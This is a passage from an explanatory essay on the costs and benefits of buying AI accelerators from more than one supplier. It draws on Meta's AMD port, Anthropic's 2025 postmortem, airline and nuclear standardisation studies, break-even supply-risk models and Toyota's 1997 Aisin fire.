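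An operator can start by listing what its two products depend on. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six such dependencies for AI tools that write software and AI tools that check it, including training data, model ancestry and the method of checking. Using a different vendor deals with only one of the six and part of another. A similar list for accelerators might look like this.

| Layer | What two brands may share | What a flaw there could do |
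|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Licensed circuit blocks or an interface standard | Both fail on the same input |
| Foundry | One manufacturing process | Both wear out early, and replacements stop |
| Memory | One maker, or one batch | Part of each brand fails |
| Cluster software | One program that assigns work to all machines | Both stand idle at once |
| Building | Power, cooling and network | Both stop at one site |

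The operator controls the items in the last two rows and can often separate them without buying new chips, for instance by running each brand under its own copy of the scheduling software, on a different version. For the other rows, the operator depends on what suppliers will disclose, and a supplier may not know where its own suppliers buy. Two products that share no parts today may share one next year, so contracts can require notice when a component's source changes.

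Records of past failures can also help show how independent two suppliers are. Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio, the observed rate of joint failures divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. If two brands are each down 1% of the time, independent failures would overlap 0.01% of the time, so an observed overlap of 0.03% gives a ratio of 3. A high ratio suggests a shared layer, and the times of the joint failures may show which one. For example, joint failures on hot afternoons point to the cooling.

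A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence, because a log contains only the triggers that have already happened. Butler and Finelli went further for software in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluding that no practical experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

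An operator can create some of the triggers itself. It can set the clocks forward several years on a few machines of each brand, which might expose firmware that misreads future dates. It can also switch off one brand at a quiet hour to see whether urgent work continues on the other, or switch off a shared service to see which machines stop. These drills find shared software and shared wiring fairly reliably, but they will not find a slow defect in the metal or silicon. Finding that requires inspecting parts and knowing who made them.

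## What does it cost to run hardware from several suppliers?

A second supplier protects a fleet only if its hardware differs from the first supplier's, and those differences cost the operator money. Adapting software to the new machines and dealing with their early breakdowns are one-time costs. For as long as both types are in service, the operator also has to test every change on both, keep two stocks of parts and spend longer finding the cause of a fault. Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic have each described some of these costs for accelerators. Airlines and nuclear builders have had the same problem for decades, and economists have measured what it cost them.

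### Getting programs to run, and to run fast

Engineers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and other makers' chips cannot run it directly. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta began training its recommendation models, which choose the posts and adverts that users see, on AMD's MI350X chip as well as Nvidia's B200. About a fifth of the paper's authors work for AMD and the rest work for Meta, which wants a credible alternative to Nvidia, so both companies benefit from a good result.

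AMD's tools translate CUDA code automatically, and most programs then work with little further effort, but many are slow. The B200 handles its threads, or streams of instructions, in groups of 32, whereas AMD's MI350X uses groups of 64, so a program written around the number 32 leaves part of the AMD chip idle. The MI350X also consists of eight smaller chips that have to coordinate whenever many threads update the same number. It could be more than ten times slower than the B200 on programs that do this constantly.

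Engineers removed that bottleneck by having each block of threads add up its own results first and then update the shared number once. This cut one program's shared updates from about a million to about a thousand and made the program up to 4.3 times as fast. The engineers also sped up the library that passes data between chips, from half the speed of Nvidia's to within 10% to 15% of it.

The largest gains came from changing the models' training to suit the chip. The MI350X has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 180 on the B200. The extra memory let Meta process more examples at a time and store intermediate results instead of calculating them twice. For a model that ranks posts in a feed, these changes raised throughput, the number of training examples processed per second, by 26%. Together with the faster programs, they raised it to 1.5 times that of the directly ported version.

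That is the best result Meta reports, and other models gained less. For this model, an operator that ported the software without tuning it would need 15,000 chips to do the work of 10,000 chips running the tuned version.

Fitting a model to one chip's memory also makes it harder to move the model back. Meta doubled the number of examples per step for another ranking model on the AMD chip, and the B200 ran out of memory at that size. If the AMD chips failed, Meta could go back to fewer examples per step and run more slowly. But it also enlarged one model to use the extra memory, and that version would need more B200s than AMD chips. The earlier reserve calculations assume any machine can take over any job, so they would underestimate the reserve needed for such a model.

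AI agents have made porting much cheaper. Meta's agents compile the translated code and use the error messages to correct it until it builds. They also write substitutes for libraries that AMD lacks. Other agents tune the small programs, called kernels, that do the arithmetic on the chip. They succeeded on more than 80% of the dozens of kernels that Meta gave them and cut development time about tenfold. One kernel had run half as fast as on the B200. After an agent rewrote it, it ran 15% to 20% faster than on the B200, and the whole training job sped up by 25%.

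Estimates of porting costs from a few years ago are therefore probably too high. A smaller company might not save as much as Meta, whose agents follow tuning rules that its engineers first worked out by hand. But Meta and AMD have published their improvements to the shared software, so other companies can build on them. The rules also carry over to other hardware. On Meta's own MTIA chips, adding up results locally made similar programs about ten times as fast. A third type of chip should therefore cost less to add than a second.

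### Equal on average

After the tuning, Meta compared the two chips on ten recommendation models in production, using the same number of chips and the same number of examples per step. The AMD chip's throughput averaged 101% of the B200's and ranged from 82% to 130%. It was slower on six of the models and faster on four, some by a wide margin. The model that ran at 82% relies on a number format that the AMD chip has no circuits for, so the chip has to replace each multiplication in that format with three others.

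The comparison applies more to Meta's data centres than to the chips in general. Meta cools both chips with air and limits the B200 to 750 watts, although the standard version runs at 1,000, while the MI350X had a limit of 1,000 watts. At those limits, the MI350X did about three quarters as much work per watt as the B200. Zhang and colleagues say that power is a small part of the total cost and that the AMD chip is cheaper overall, but they give no prices.

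The chips' relative speed varies by model, so an operator with both can run each model on the faster one. If Meta's ten models used equal amounts of hardware and each ran on its faster chip, throughput would average about 7% more than on B200s alone. A mixed fleet can therefore recover some of its extra cost in normal operation, if the mix of work matches the mix of chips.

### The first months of a new product

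New hardware fails in ways that nobody has yet catalogued. Meta had to learn to handle three kinds of failure on AMD's MI350X: memory errors, faults when the smaller chips inside it access memory, and silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without crashing. The failure rate of training jobs has more than halved from its peak. Zhang and colleagues describe it as still approaching that of the Nvidia fleet, so the AMD chips were presumably less reliable at the time of writing, but they publish neither rate.

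Meta also had to build monitoring for AMD's chips that it already had for Nvidia's. To catch silent errors, its software repeats a training step and checks whether the result is the same. If it isn't, all the chips in a server do the same calculation, and the server is taken out of use if one chip's result differs from the majority. When Meta used the same check to screen new servers, it caught more than twice as many cases as AMD's own tool. Comparing identical chips can find a broken one but not a design error, because all of them would give the same wrong answer. Comparing the two makers' chips can reveal a design error, and Meta found that the training error of the same model differed by less than 0.3% between them.

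*SIGMA* (2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes training a large language model on 2,048 newly introduced accelerators, whose maker it does not name. At first, a cluster of more than 1,600 chips averaged 5.5 disruptions a day, and the typical large job ran for less than three hours before something failed. Many failures had no defined error code, so alarms designed for older hardware missed them.

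Between March and July 2025, automation cut the average time to resume a job after a failure from two and a half hours to about ten minutes, and the longest run without interruption rose from 24 hours to 80. The share of the cluster's time spent on useful work reached 94%, up from about 85% in April and May. The team's claim of a nearly eightfold improvement overstates the gain because it starts from 12%, the figure for the month of the launch. A fairer estimate is that early problems reduced the cluster's useful capacity by about a tenth for two months, though lack of demand may explain some of that.

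Unfamiliar hardware also makes it harder to find the source of a failure. The team needed four days to trace one training failure to a numerical bug in the chip's software. Two other failures took 11 and 14 days to trace, and both came from mistakes in the model's design that would have caused trouble on any chip. To separate the two kinds of mistake in advance, the engineers ran each component on both the new chips and an established platform, and investigated any that gave noticeably different results. The main training run then had one stability problem in 75 days. An operator with only the new chips would have had no established platform to compare against.

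Twelve weeks of tuning doubled the model's training speed, from 10% of the chips' theoretical maximum to 21%. Some of that gain came from adjustments engineers make on any hardware, such as processing more data per step, so the low starting speed was not entirely due to the hardware being new.

New hardware can also cause problems for an operator that has only one supplier. Google retunes its software for every new generation of its own chips, and the geared turbofan engine wore out early for airlines that flew no other engine. An operator that would otherwise buy its first supplier's next model should therefore attribute to the second supplier only the difference between the two products' early problems.

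### Testing every change everywhere

Anthropic runs its Claude AI models on Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Users are supposed to get answers of the same quality from all three, so the company has to check every infrastructure change on every platform and configuration. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes what happened when the company's checks missed three overlapping faults.

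| Fault | Began | First fix | Reached Amazon's and Google's cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 4 September | Yes, up to 0.18% of requests |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers produced stray characters | 25 August | 2 September | No |
| New code triggered a hidden bug in the TPU compiler | 25–26 August | 4 September | No |

The compiler fault shows how much work an extra platform can create. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Google's compiler for the TPU had a bug that could make Claude discard the most likely next word. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem, which also happened to hide this bug. The following August its engineers removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. The errors then appeared or disappeared depending on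 which operations ran before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually isolated the bug by showing that the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

A company that used only Nvidia chips would not have had either of the TPU faults, but Anthropic's mix of hardware limited how far they spread. Both occurred only on TPU servers, so they did not affect requests that ran on Trainium or Nvidia chips. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were also unaffected, but the difference between chips may not be the only reason. Anthropic had applied the wrong setting only to its own service's TPU servers, so it would not have affected a partner's TPUs either.

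The routing fault was in the software that assigns requests to servers, not in any chip. It also affected the cloud services, though to very different degrees. On Anthropic's own service, it initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. A routine change to the balance of traffic raised that share to a peak of 16% on 31 August. On Google's service, the share never exceeded 0.0004%.

Because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, users' complaints were contradictory and looked like random variation. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, more than three weeks after the routing fault began. Mixed hardware was only part of the reason for the delay. The company says its quality tests were also too insensitive, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading the conversations that had gone wrong. It has since built more sensitive tests and planned to run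 them continuously on live servers, which takes more work as the number of platforms grows.

### Spares, staff and orders

An operator with two types of machine needs two stocks of spares, because a part from one does not fit the other. For a large operator, this adds few spares relative to the size of the fleet. In the earlier example, a fleet of 10,000 machines, each down 1% of the time, needed 140 spares to cover all but about one day in 10,000. Two separate fleets of 5,000 need just under 160 between them for the same protection. The increase is proportionally larger for a small operator. A fleet of 100 machines needs six spares, but two fleets of 50 need five each, which is two thirds more in total.

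Staff are harder to split between two types of hardware than parts are, because fewer technicians and programmers know both types than know just one. Smaller orders may also mean smaller discounts, but a buyer with two suppliers can use each one's offer to bargain with the other. Meta lists the freedom to choose the cheapest chip as the first benefit of its mixed fleet. Outsiders can't tell which effect on price is larger, because big buyers rarely publish what they pay for accelerators.

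### What airlines pay for mixed fleets

Airlines have to file detailed accounts, so economists can compare many operators over many years. *Fleet Standardization and Airline Performance* (Zou, Yu and Dresner, 2012) studies 28 American airlines from 1999 to 2009. It measures how uniform each fleet was by squaring each type's share of the fleet and adding the squares, so a fleet of one type scores 1 and a fleet split evenly between two types scores 0.5. It scores makers (Boeing or Airbus), families (Boeing 737 or 757) and models (737-300 or 737-800) separately, and estimates how uniformity at each level affects the cost of flying one seat for one mile.

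The cost was lower for more uniform fleets. With H for the uniformity score, the estimates imply that it is proportional to

H(model)^−0.06 × H(family)^−0.08

The table applies this formula to some simple fleets, with one model in each family unless stated otherwise.

| Fleet | Extra cost per seat-mile compared with a single model |
|---|---|
| 90% one family, 10% another | 3% |
| 80% one family, 20% another | 6% |
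| Half and half, two models of one family | 4% |
| Half and half, two families | 10% |
| Three equal families | 17% |

Zou and colleagues illustrate the result with Southwest Airlines, which flew only Boeing 737s in 2007, and American Airlines, which flew several families of aircraft. With American's mixture, Southwest's cost per seat-mile would have been about 12% higher. An even split between suppliers costs the most to run here, although it needed the least spare capacity in the earlier reserve calculations.

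The number of makers had no significant effect of its own once the study accounted for aircraft models and families. Airlines pay for the differences between their aircraft, whoever builds them. Nuclear regulators likewise judge protection more by the design than by the maker. The cheapest second supplier will therefore tend to be one whose product is nearly the same as the first supplier's, which also protects the buyer least.

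The 10% figure is probably too high. Airlines with uniform fleets are often low-cost carriers, which save money in many other ways, and the study can't account for all of them, though it does adjust for wages, fuel prices, route lengths and productivity. AirInsight, an industry consultancy, calculated that adding ten aircraft of a new type makes operating costs only 1.5% to 2% higher than adding ten more of the existing type. The two estimates are closer than they look, because ten aircraft are a small part of most large fleets, and the formula gives about 3% when the new type makes up a tenth of the fleet. AirInsight adds that a new aircraft with a 10% economic advantage would easily cover the extra cost.

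Size does not seem to make a mixed fleet cheaper for airlines, even though a large airline can have many aircraft of each type. *How fleet commonality influences low-cost airline operating performance* (Brüggen and Klose, 2010) found that more uniform fleets were associated with better performance among 28 low-cost airlines, especially those with larger fleets. Airlines also act as if uniformity were worth paying for. *An empirical model of airline fleet standardization in Brazil* (Narcizo, Oliveira and Dresner, 2020) found that most mergers left the combined airline with a more mixed fleet, which it then gradually made more uniform again.

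Uniform fleets also have a drawback, since one size of aircraft suits only some routes. Zou and colleagues found that airlines with fewer models had lower profit margins, even after accounting for the savings. In their simulation, Southwest earned slightly more after adding a larger version of the 737, even though its costs rose a little. Adding a different family, the Boeing 717, reduced its margin from 9.7% to 7.8%. Southwest had acquired 88 of the 717s when it bought another airline, and it leased them all to a competitor.

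### Learning by building the same thing again

The strongest argument for uniformity is that people get better at what they repeat. In *Standardization, diversity and learning* (1996), the economists Paul David and Geoffrey Rothwell weighed this against the value of variety in nuclear power. An industry gains experience quickly by building one design, but trying several lets it find out which is best. They argued that the lack of standardisation in the United States had made construction costs rise sharply.

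French and American construction records support the first half of that argument. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) found that a reactor cost 12.4% less when it was the second of its model from the same architect-engineer, the firm that manages the construction. Experience with other models brought no significant saving, and neither did other firms' experience with the same model. Building several designs at once also lengthened construction, which raised costs.

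The 12.4% may be too high. The same calculation also gives a cost reduction of 0.124% for each 1% of extra experience, which would mean that doubling experience, such as going from one reactor to two, saves about 8%. At that rate, eight reactors of one design would still cost about 6% less than four each of two designs.

The effect of standardisation is hard to isolate in nuclear construction. France had one utility managing all its projects, while the United States had many, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island delayed American reactors much more than French ones. Despite standardisation, French costs more than doubled between 1980 and 2000, though American costs rose far more.

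Uniformity also helped plants once they were running. In *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, Lester (1993) reports that American reactors performed considerably worse because their designs varied, whereas French reactors gained from being alike. Lester also attributes part of the American shortfall to the scarcity of sites with several reactors.

Some flaws also show up sooner in a uniform fleet. Suppose a flaw appears on average once in a million machine-days. In a fleet of 10,000 identical machines, it will appear after about 100 days, and one fix then protects them all. If the fleet has 5,000 machines of each of two types, a flaw in one type takes about 200 days to appear, and the fix protects only half the fleet.

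A company also learns from other buyers' experience, which favours the most popular product. By the time it buys a widely used chip, thousands of other users may have found the worst faults. With a less common chip, it has to find more of them itself, as Meta did with silent data corruption.

But this kind of learning works only when a flaw appears in one machine before the others. It does not help when firmware misreads a date and stops every machine at once. Slow damage, such as the corrosion in EDF's reactors, leaves time to inspect the other machines, though many of them may need repairs too.

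An industry can also buy from several suppliers temporarily, to learn which design to standardize on. In 2000 China had reactors in operation or under construction from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers, partly because of how it had to finance them. Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, argued that this could be a sensible first stage if China compared the designs carefully and ran the plants before choosing one as its standard. An AI company could similarly try two brands of accelerator for a year and then buy only the better one. It would get most of the savings of a uniform fleet, but it would lose its protection against a fault in the chip it chose.

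## When is a second supplier worth its price?

A second supplier costs money every year but pays off only when a fault would otherwise have stopped the whole fleet. An operator can calculate how often such faults would have to occur to justify the cost. The dollar figures below are illustrative.

### A break-even probability

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on its fleet and a second supplier adds 8% to that, slightly less than the airline study suggests for an even split between two families of aircraft. Each year, each supplier has a probability q of a fault that stops all its machines for about six months. If the whole fleet stops, the company loses $600 million. If half of it stops, the company moves its most valuable jobs to the working half and loses only $100 million.

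With one supplier, the average loss is 600q million dollars a year. With two, a half outage is about twice as likely as a total outage was, but costs a sixth as much, so the average loss is about 200q million. The chance that both suppliers fail in the same year is too small to matter here. The second supplier therefore saves 400q million a year and costs 8 million, so it breaks even at q = 8/400, or 2% a year, which is one long fault per supplier every 50 years.

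A company that rents out all its machines at one price would lose $300 million in a half outage, exactly half what it would lose in a total outage, so a second supplier would never pay for itself just by making outages smaller.

Shared layers also weaken the case. If half of all faults come from a layer that both suppliers depend on, the second supplier helps only with the other half. It then saves 200q, and the break-even doubles to 4%. Berger, Gerstenfeld and Zeng (2004), in *How many suppliers are best*, built a decision tree on the same distinction, with "super-events" that affect many or all suppliers and "unique events" that affect only one. In general, the break-even is

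q = K / [(1 − β) × (L(all) − 2 × L(half))]

where K is the extra yearly cost, β is the share of faults that hit both suppliers, and L(all) and L(half) are the costs of a total and a half outage. The table shows what happens to the 2% when one input changes.

| Input | Value in the example | Break-even if halved | Break-even if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the second supplier | $8 million a year | 1% | 4% |
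| Cost of a total outage | $600 million | 8% | 0.8% |
| Cost of a half outage | $100 million | 1.6% | 4% |

The cost of a total outage matters most, so an operator should put more work into estimating it than into calculating the exact overhead. That cost depends heavily on how long the fault lasts. At the same rate of loss, a one-day outage of the whole fleet costs about $3.3 million, and each supplier would have to have three or four such faults a year before a second supplier paid for itself. Only long faults count towards the 2%, and those are the rarest.

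Birge, Capponi and Chen found a similar threshold in a model of supply networks. A firm benefits from relying on one supplier only if that supplier is unlikely to default. Otherwise, using several suppliers is more cost-effective.

### How well can anyone know q?

An operator cannot tell from its own record whether q is above or below 2%. If faults occur at random, it would need about 150 years without one to rule out a rate above 2% with 95% confidence. It therefore has to use the record of similar fleets, which is easy to miscount.

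Well-known failures such as HPE's drives, EDF's reactors and Pratt & Whitney's engine disks show that fleet-wide faults happen, but not how often, because nobody has counted the product lines that ran for years without one. An operator can estimate the rate better by first listing comparable products, such as every server model that it and its peers bought over 20 years, and only then looking up which of them had a long fleet-wide fault. It should also count years per product rather than per customer, since ten companies that run the same chip for ten years provide ten years of evidence about its design, not a hundred.

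Suppose the list covers 100 product-years and includes two long faults. The best estimate of q is then 2%, which is exactly the break-even value, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24% to 7.2%. The second supplier loses about $7 million a year at the bottom of that range and gains about $21 million at the top. Because the range extends much further above 2% than below it, the average of the plausible values is higher than the best estimate, at 2.5% to 3% under common statistical assumptions. Uncertainty about q therefore modestly favors buying from the second supplier.

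*Facility Location Decisions with Random Disruptions and Imperfect Estimation* also found that, for companies deciding where to build sites that might fail, underestimating the probability of a disruption raised expected costs more than overestimating it. If the range of estimates is too wide to average, a planner can choose the plan that does best in the worst case considered, as in *Robust Facility Location Under Disruptions*.

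Experience rarely corrects a bad decision either. If q is really 4%, relying on one supplier costs the company an average of $8 million a year more than using two. But the company has a 66% chance of going ten years without a fault, after which the manager who refused the second supplier can show savings of $80 million.

In *Strategic Sourcing Under Severe Disruption Risk* (2021), Goldschmidt, Kremer and colleagues had laboratory participants choose between one cheap supplier and several, with rare disruptions that could wipe out the profits of several rounds. Participants strongly favoured too few suppliers. According to Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, 457 people made more than 91,000 decisions, and about 80% of the people chose badly. Many stuck with one supplier even when the researchers made that choice far more expensive in the long run. In another experiment, however,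 buyers showed the opposite bias, splitting their orders where theory favoured a single supplier.

### Risk aversion and bankruptcy

The 2% break-even assumes that losing $600 million once is as bad as losing $6 million a hundred times. Most companies would rather have the small losses. Economists often represent this preference with the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of it is equally bad at any level of wealth. For a company worth $1 billion, this lowers the break-even from 2% to about 1.1%.

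The threat of bankruptcy can matter more. Suppose the company is worth $2 billion, mostly because of its future profits, but could not raise $600 million in a crisis. A total outage would then cost the owners the whole $2 billion, and the second supplier would pay for itself at one fault every 225 years (q = 8/1,800).

But a company close to failure has the weakest reason to pay for protection, because its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth only $250 million, their break-even rises to 16%, and lenders and others bear the rest of the damage.

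### Stock or a second supplier?

Tomlin's *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies for Managing Supply Chain Disruption Risks* (2006) is the standard analysis of this choice for purchased goods. It models a firm that buys one product and can choose between a cheap supplier that sometimes stops delivering and a reliable one that costs more. The firm can also hold stock. For the same percentage of downtime at the cheap supplier, the reliable supplier is the better choice when disruptions are rare and long, and holding stock is better when they are frequent and short.

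A supplier that is down 2% of the time might stop for a week every year or for a year every half century. A week's stock covers the short stoppages, and the firm uses it every year. Covering the year-long stoppage would take about 50 times as much stock, which might sit unused for decades. The reliable supplier's higher price is the same in both cases.

In the simplest version of the model, the firm does best by using only one of three measures, which are holding stock, buying everything from the reliable supplier, and accepting the losses. Combining stock with some purchases from the reliable supplier can be better if the firm is averse to risk or the cheap supplier's capacity is limited. In the fleet example, accepting the losses is the right decision when q is well below 2%.

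Tomlin's result concerns interrupted deliveries, so applying it to common-mode faults needs care. A stock of identical accelerators would keep an operator running during a blockade, but it would not help with a logic error in the chip, because the spares would have the same error.

Stock also loses value with age. In *Better Decisions Through Science*, an article from the Tuck business school, Tomlin, who teaches there, contrasts medicines, which stay in demand for years, with fashion, where a stockpile soon becomes worthless. Accelerators are closer to fashion, since a chip stored for three years has to compete with much faster ones. Tomlin also doubts that any company could have stocked enough to get through the pandemic, because tying up so much money would have ruined it beforehand.

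### The fire at Aisin

A company without a second supplier may hope to find one after a disaster. Toyota is the best-known company to have done so. Before dawn on 1 February 1997, a fire at a factory of Aisin Seiki, a Japanese car-parts maker, destroyed the production lines for a brake valve that helps prevent skids. The valve was about the size of a cigarette packet and cost roughly 1,000 yen. Aisin made 32,500 a day, all in one building, and supplied about 90% of the valves Toyota bought in Japan. Stocks would last two or three days. By 5 February nearly all of Toyota's Japanese plants had stopped.

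Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997), in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, reconstructed the recovery from interviews with managers at six of the companies involved. Aisin sent its drawings to other firms, and 62 of them began making the valves, including a sewing machine maker that had never made car parts. They used general-purpose machines, which were much slower than Aisin's specialized ones. Nobody negotiated payment beforehand. A supplier with 320 employees produced the first valves three days after the fire, and by 10 February all of Toyota's plants were running at close to normal volume.

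How much the outsiders contributed is uncertain. Nishiguchi and Beaudet write that Aisin itself made less than 10% of the valves when Toyota returned to full production. Whitney, Luo and Heller, who later visited Aisin, write in *The Benefits and Constraints of Temporary Sourcing Diversification in Supply Chain Disruption* (2014) that substitutes met no more than about 30% of Aisin's needs at any time. Part of the gap may come from whether Aisin's affiliates count as outsiders. Either way, the improvised supply gave Aisin time to repair its own machines.

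Toyota went on buying nearly all its valves from one source. In CommerceNet's *Toyota Manages Quick Recovery from Fire*, a reposted press report, Toyota's head of production control calls this a calculated risk that keeps production lean, though the company admits it had left fire out of the calculation. A rough check suggests the choice was defensible. Assuming 250 working days a year, Aisin's annual output for all its customers was worth about 9 billion yen. A second source that added 8% would have cost about 0.7 billion yen a year. Nishiguchi and Beaudet estimate Toyota's unavoidable losses from the fire at 20 to 30 billion yen. A second source that prevented all of those losses would have broken even if such a fire happened about once every 35 years.

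Improvised substitution fails when the part is too specialised. In July 2007 an earthquake damaged the factory of Riken, which made about half of Japan's piston rings, which seal an engine's cylinders. Each ring's design and manufacturing method take about three years to develop together with the engine, so even another piston-ring maker could not step in. Carmakers and equipment firms instead sent about 650 people to repair the factory. Riken restarted production within a week and fully recovered within two, but Toyota alone lost the production of more than 120,000 cars. Whitney and colleagues think that most parts of complex products are more like piston rings than brake valves. They also attribute the quick recovery partly to luck, since a much stronger earthquake might have ruined Riken's machines for months.

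An accelerator is even harder to copy than a piston ring. An operator could still move its work to another maker's chips, and AI agents have made porting programs cheaper, but the operator would need to find enough of those chips for sale that month.

Toyota's rescue also depended on the valve's design being sound. If the design had contained a dangerous flaw, the 62 firms that worked from Aisin's drawings would have reproduced it.

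*Recovering from Supply Interruptions* (Jain, Girotra and Netessine, 2016) found broader support for Toyota's approach. It used more than two million American import records to estimate how quickly companies' purchases returned to normal after an interruption. Recovery was 16% faster for companies with one standard deviation fewer suppliers, and 20% faster for those whose supplier relationships were one standard deviation longer. A large customer probably has more influence over who gets help first. But the records measure how quickly deliveries recover, not how often they fail or whether the goods work, so they offer little evidence about common-mode faults.

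### Cheaper protections

Several other measures cost less than an evenly split fleet, and each covers a different part of the risk.

| Protection | What it covers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Spares of the same model | Late deliveries and scattered breakdowns | Design flaws, which the spares share |
| Mixed production batches and ages | Bad material, wear, counters that run out | Mistakes in the basic design |
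| Staged updates | Bad updates that cause trouble quickly | Hardware flaws and faults tied to a date |
| Agreed load-shedding | Partial outages | Faults that stop every machine |
| Older machines kept in store | Flaws in the newer design | Flaws in software that both generations run |
| A small second line that can grow | Flaws in the main supplier's product | Shared layers and sold-out markets |
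| Insurance | Part of the lost income | The lost work itself |

Mixed batches and staged updates cost so little that most operators should use them whether or not they add a second supplier. Agreed load-shedding, in which some customers accept cuts in return for a lower price, makes a second supplier more attractive because it reduces the cost of a half outage. If that cost falls from $100 million to $50 million, the break-even falls from 2% to 1.6%.

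Older machines have the opposite effect, because they reduce the cost of a total outage. Suppose the company spends $1.5 million a year to keep enough retired machines in working order for the most urgent tenth of its work, which cuts the cost of a total outage from $600 million to $350 million. The old machines pay for themselves at q = 0.6%. With them in place, a second supplier saves only 150q, and its break-even rises to 5.3%. The old machines must not share the fault that stops the new ones, and somebody has to start them up regularly to check that they still work.

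If the second supplier provides a tenth of the fleet, the extra cost is about 3%, or $3 million, by the airline formula. If losing the main supplier then costs $350 million and losing the second costs $10 million, the expected saving is $240q million. The break-even value of q is 1.25%, lower than for an even split. The 3% may be too low for computers, because porting and testing software costs nearly as much for 1,000 machines as for 5,000. At 5%, the advantage over an even split disappears.

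The small line is worth more if the company can expand it during an emergency. Tomlin found that the best plan often includes calling on a reliable supplier that can raise its output, and that this can cut costs significantly. When disruptions are rare, however, arrangements that are already running tend to do better. The company should therefore give the small line real work all year, which also shows whether its software still runs.

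Protection against disruption is easier to justify when it is also useful in ordinary times. The review *Balancing Resilience and Efficiency* (Lücker, Timonina-Farkas and Seifert, 2025) calls such measures "dual-purpose" and those that help only in a disruption "dedicated". The drug company Roche holds dedicated stocks of its patented medicines, whose high margins make the expense worthwhile. Makers of cheap generic drugs often hold none, and shortages are common. An operator with thin margins should first consider measures that also earn money in normal operation, such as a second line that runs ordinary jobs.

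The company can also pay to make its only supplier more reliable. Tomlin and colleagues compared this option with adding a second supplier, according to Tuck's *Strengthening the Weakest Link*. Suppose q is 3% and the company can halve it by spending $2 million a year on extra testing and factory inspections. That saves $9 million a year on average, and with q at 1.5% a second supplier no longer breaks even. After its earthquake, Riken similarly reinforced its buildings, bolted down its machines and moved a week's stock closer to its customers.

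### Bargaining power and scarce supply

Many companies take on a second supplier for reasons that have little to do with faults, most commonly to get a lower price. The savings can easily outweigh everything else in the break-even calculation. If the company spends $60 million of its yearly $100 million on machines, and competition lowers their price by 10%, the second supplier's net cost falls from $8 million to $2 million and the break-even falls from 2% to 0.5%. With a discount of just over 13%, the savings cover the full cost of the second supplier even if no fault ever happens.

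The US government made this kind of calculation when deciding whether to develop a second engine for the F-35 fighter. GAO, Congress's audit office, estimated in 2007 that one engine maker would cost $53.4 billion over the life of the programme and that keeping a second would add $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, or 7% to 8%. Competition would have to cut costs by 10.3% to 12.3% to recover the money. In 2010, GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* gave a similar range and noted that the Air Force had projected savings at least as large from competition over the F-16's engines.

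The Pentagon disagreed. According to GAO (2011), it judged that the long-term savings would probably not justify spending another $2.9 billion up to 2016, and it ended the programme. Both sides' estimates depended on price. GAO listed better operational readiness among the benefits but put no figure on it, so the total left out the value of protection against a flaw in the only engine.

Lücker and colleagues describe a model in which a buyer is worse off with a backup supplier, because the suppliers set their prices in response to the buyer's purchasing plan. In another model, a buyer prefers two suppliers that tend to fail together, because they compete harder and charge less. A company that chooses its second supplier for bargaining power may therefore end up with one that gives little protection.

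A second supplier can also help when the first can't fill orders. In March 2000, lightning caused a fire at a Philips chip factory in New Mexico that supplied the phone makers Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia almost immediately began moving its orders to other Philips plants and to Japanese and American suppliers, according to *Managing Risk to Avoid Supply-Chain Breakdown* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Ericsson had fewer suppliers to turn to. Jain and colleagues cite the two companies as the standard example in favour of diversifying suppliers.

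Early in the pandemic, carmakers cut their chip orders, expecting to raise them again later, but lost their place in the queue when makers of computers, games and phones took the factory capacity. Tomlin concluded that companies should be careful about stopping supply on the assumption that it will come back quickly.

Splitting orders also makes the buyer a smaller customer of each supplier, and Jain and colleagues point out that large buyers have more leverage when several firms compete for the same spare capacity. A company that wants a second supplier mainly as insurance against shortages should therefore ask both suppliers to guarantee a minimum quantity in writing.

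## Why can careful buyers leave a whole sector exposed?

The break-even calculation for a second supplier includes only the buyer's own losses. A fleet-wide fault also hurts other people, and the harm is worst when a whole sector stops at once, for example because every city bought the same bus. This can happen even when each buyer chose the best product at the best price.

### The cost that no buyer counts

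Suppose ten firms need the same kind of machine, and product A costs each of them $4 million a year less than product B. Each product has a 2% chance per year of a fault that stops every copy. A firm that stops alone loses $100 million. Each additional firm that stops at the same time adds $20 million to that loss, because repairs take longer and spare machines are harder to rent. If all ten firms run A, a fault costs each of them $280 million, or $5.6 million a year on average.

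A firm that switched to B would no longer stop at the same time as the others, so its average loss would fall to $2 million a year. This would save it $3.6 million, but switching would cost $4 million, so it stays with A. The switch would also save the other nine firms $20 million each whenever A failed, an average of $3.6 million a year in total. The group as a whole would therefore save $7.2 million for the same $4 million. The group does best if two or three firms run B, but no firm switches because the first to do so would lose money.

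Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people who have no part in the decision. A 2004 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker made this argument about popular software, whose buyers raise the risk for its other users and have "no incentive to avoid this harm to others". It also argued that the other users have no practical way to pay a buyer to choose differently. In the example, the nine firms would need to offer the tenth only a little over $400,000 a year between them, but each would prefer that the others paid. The firms may not even know that they share a supplier. In *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), Jonathan Shelby of Oxford argues that a firm cannot see such a shared dependency from its own position.

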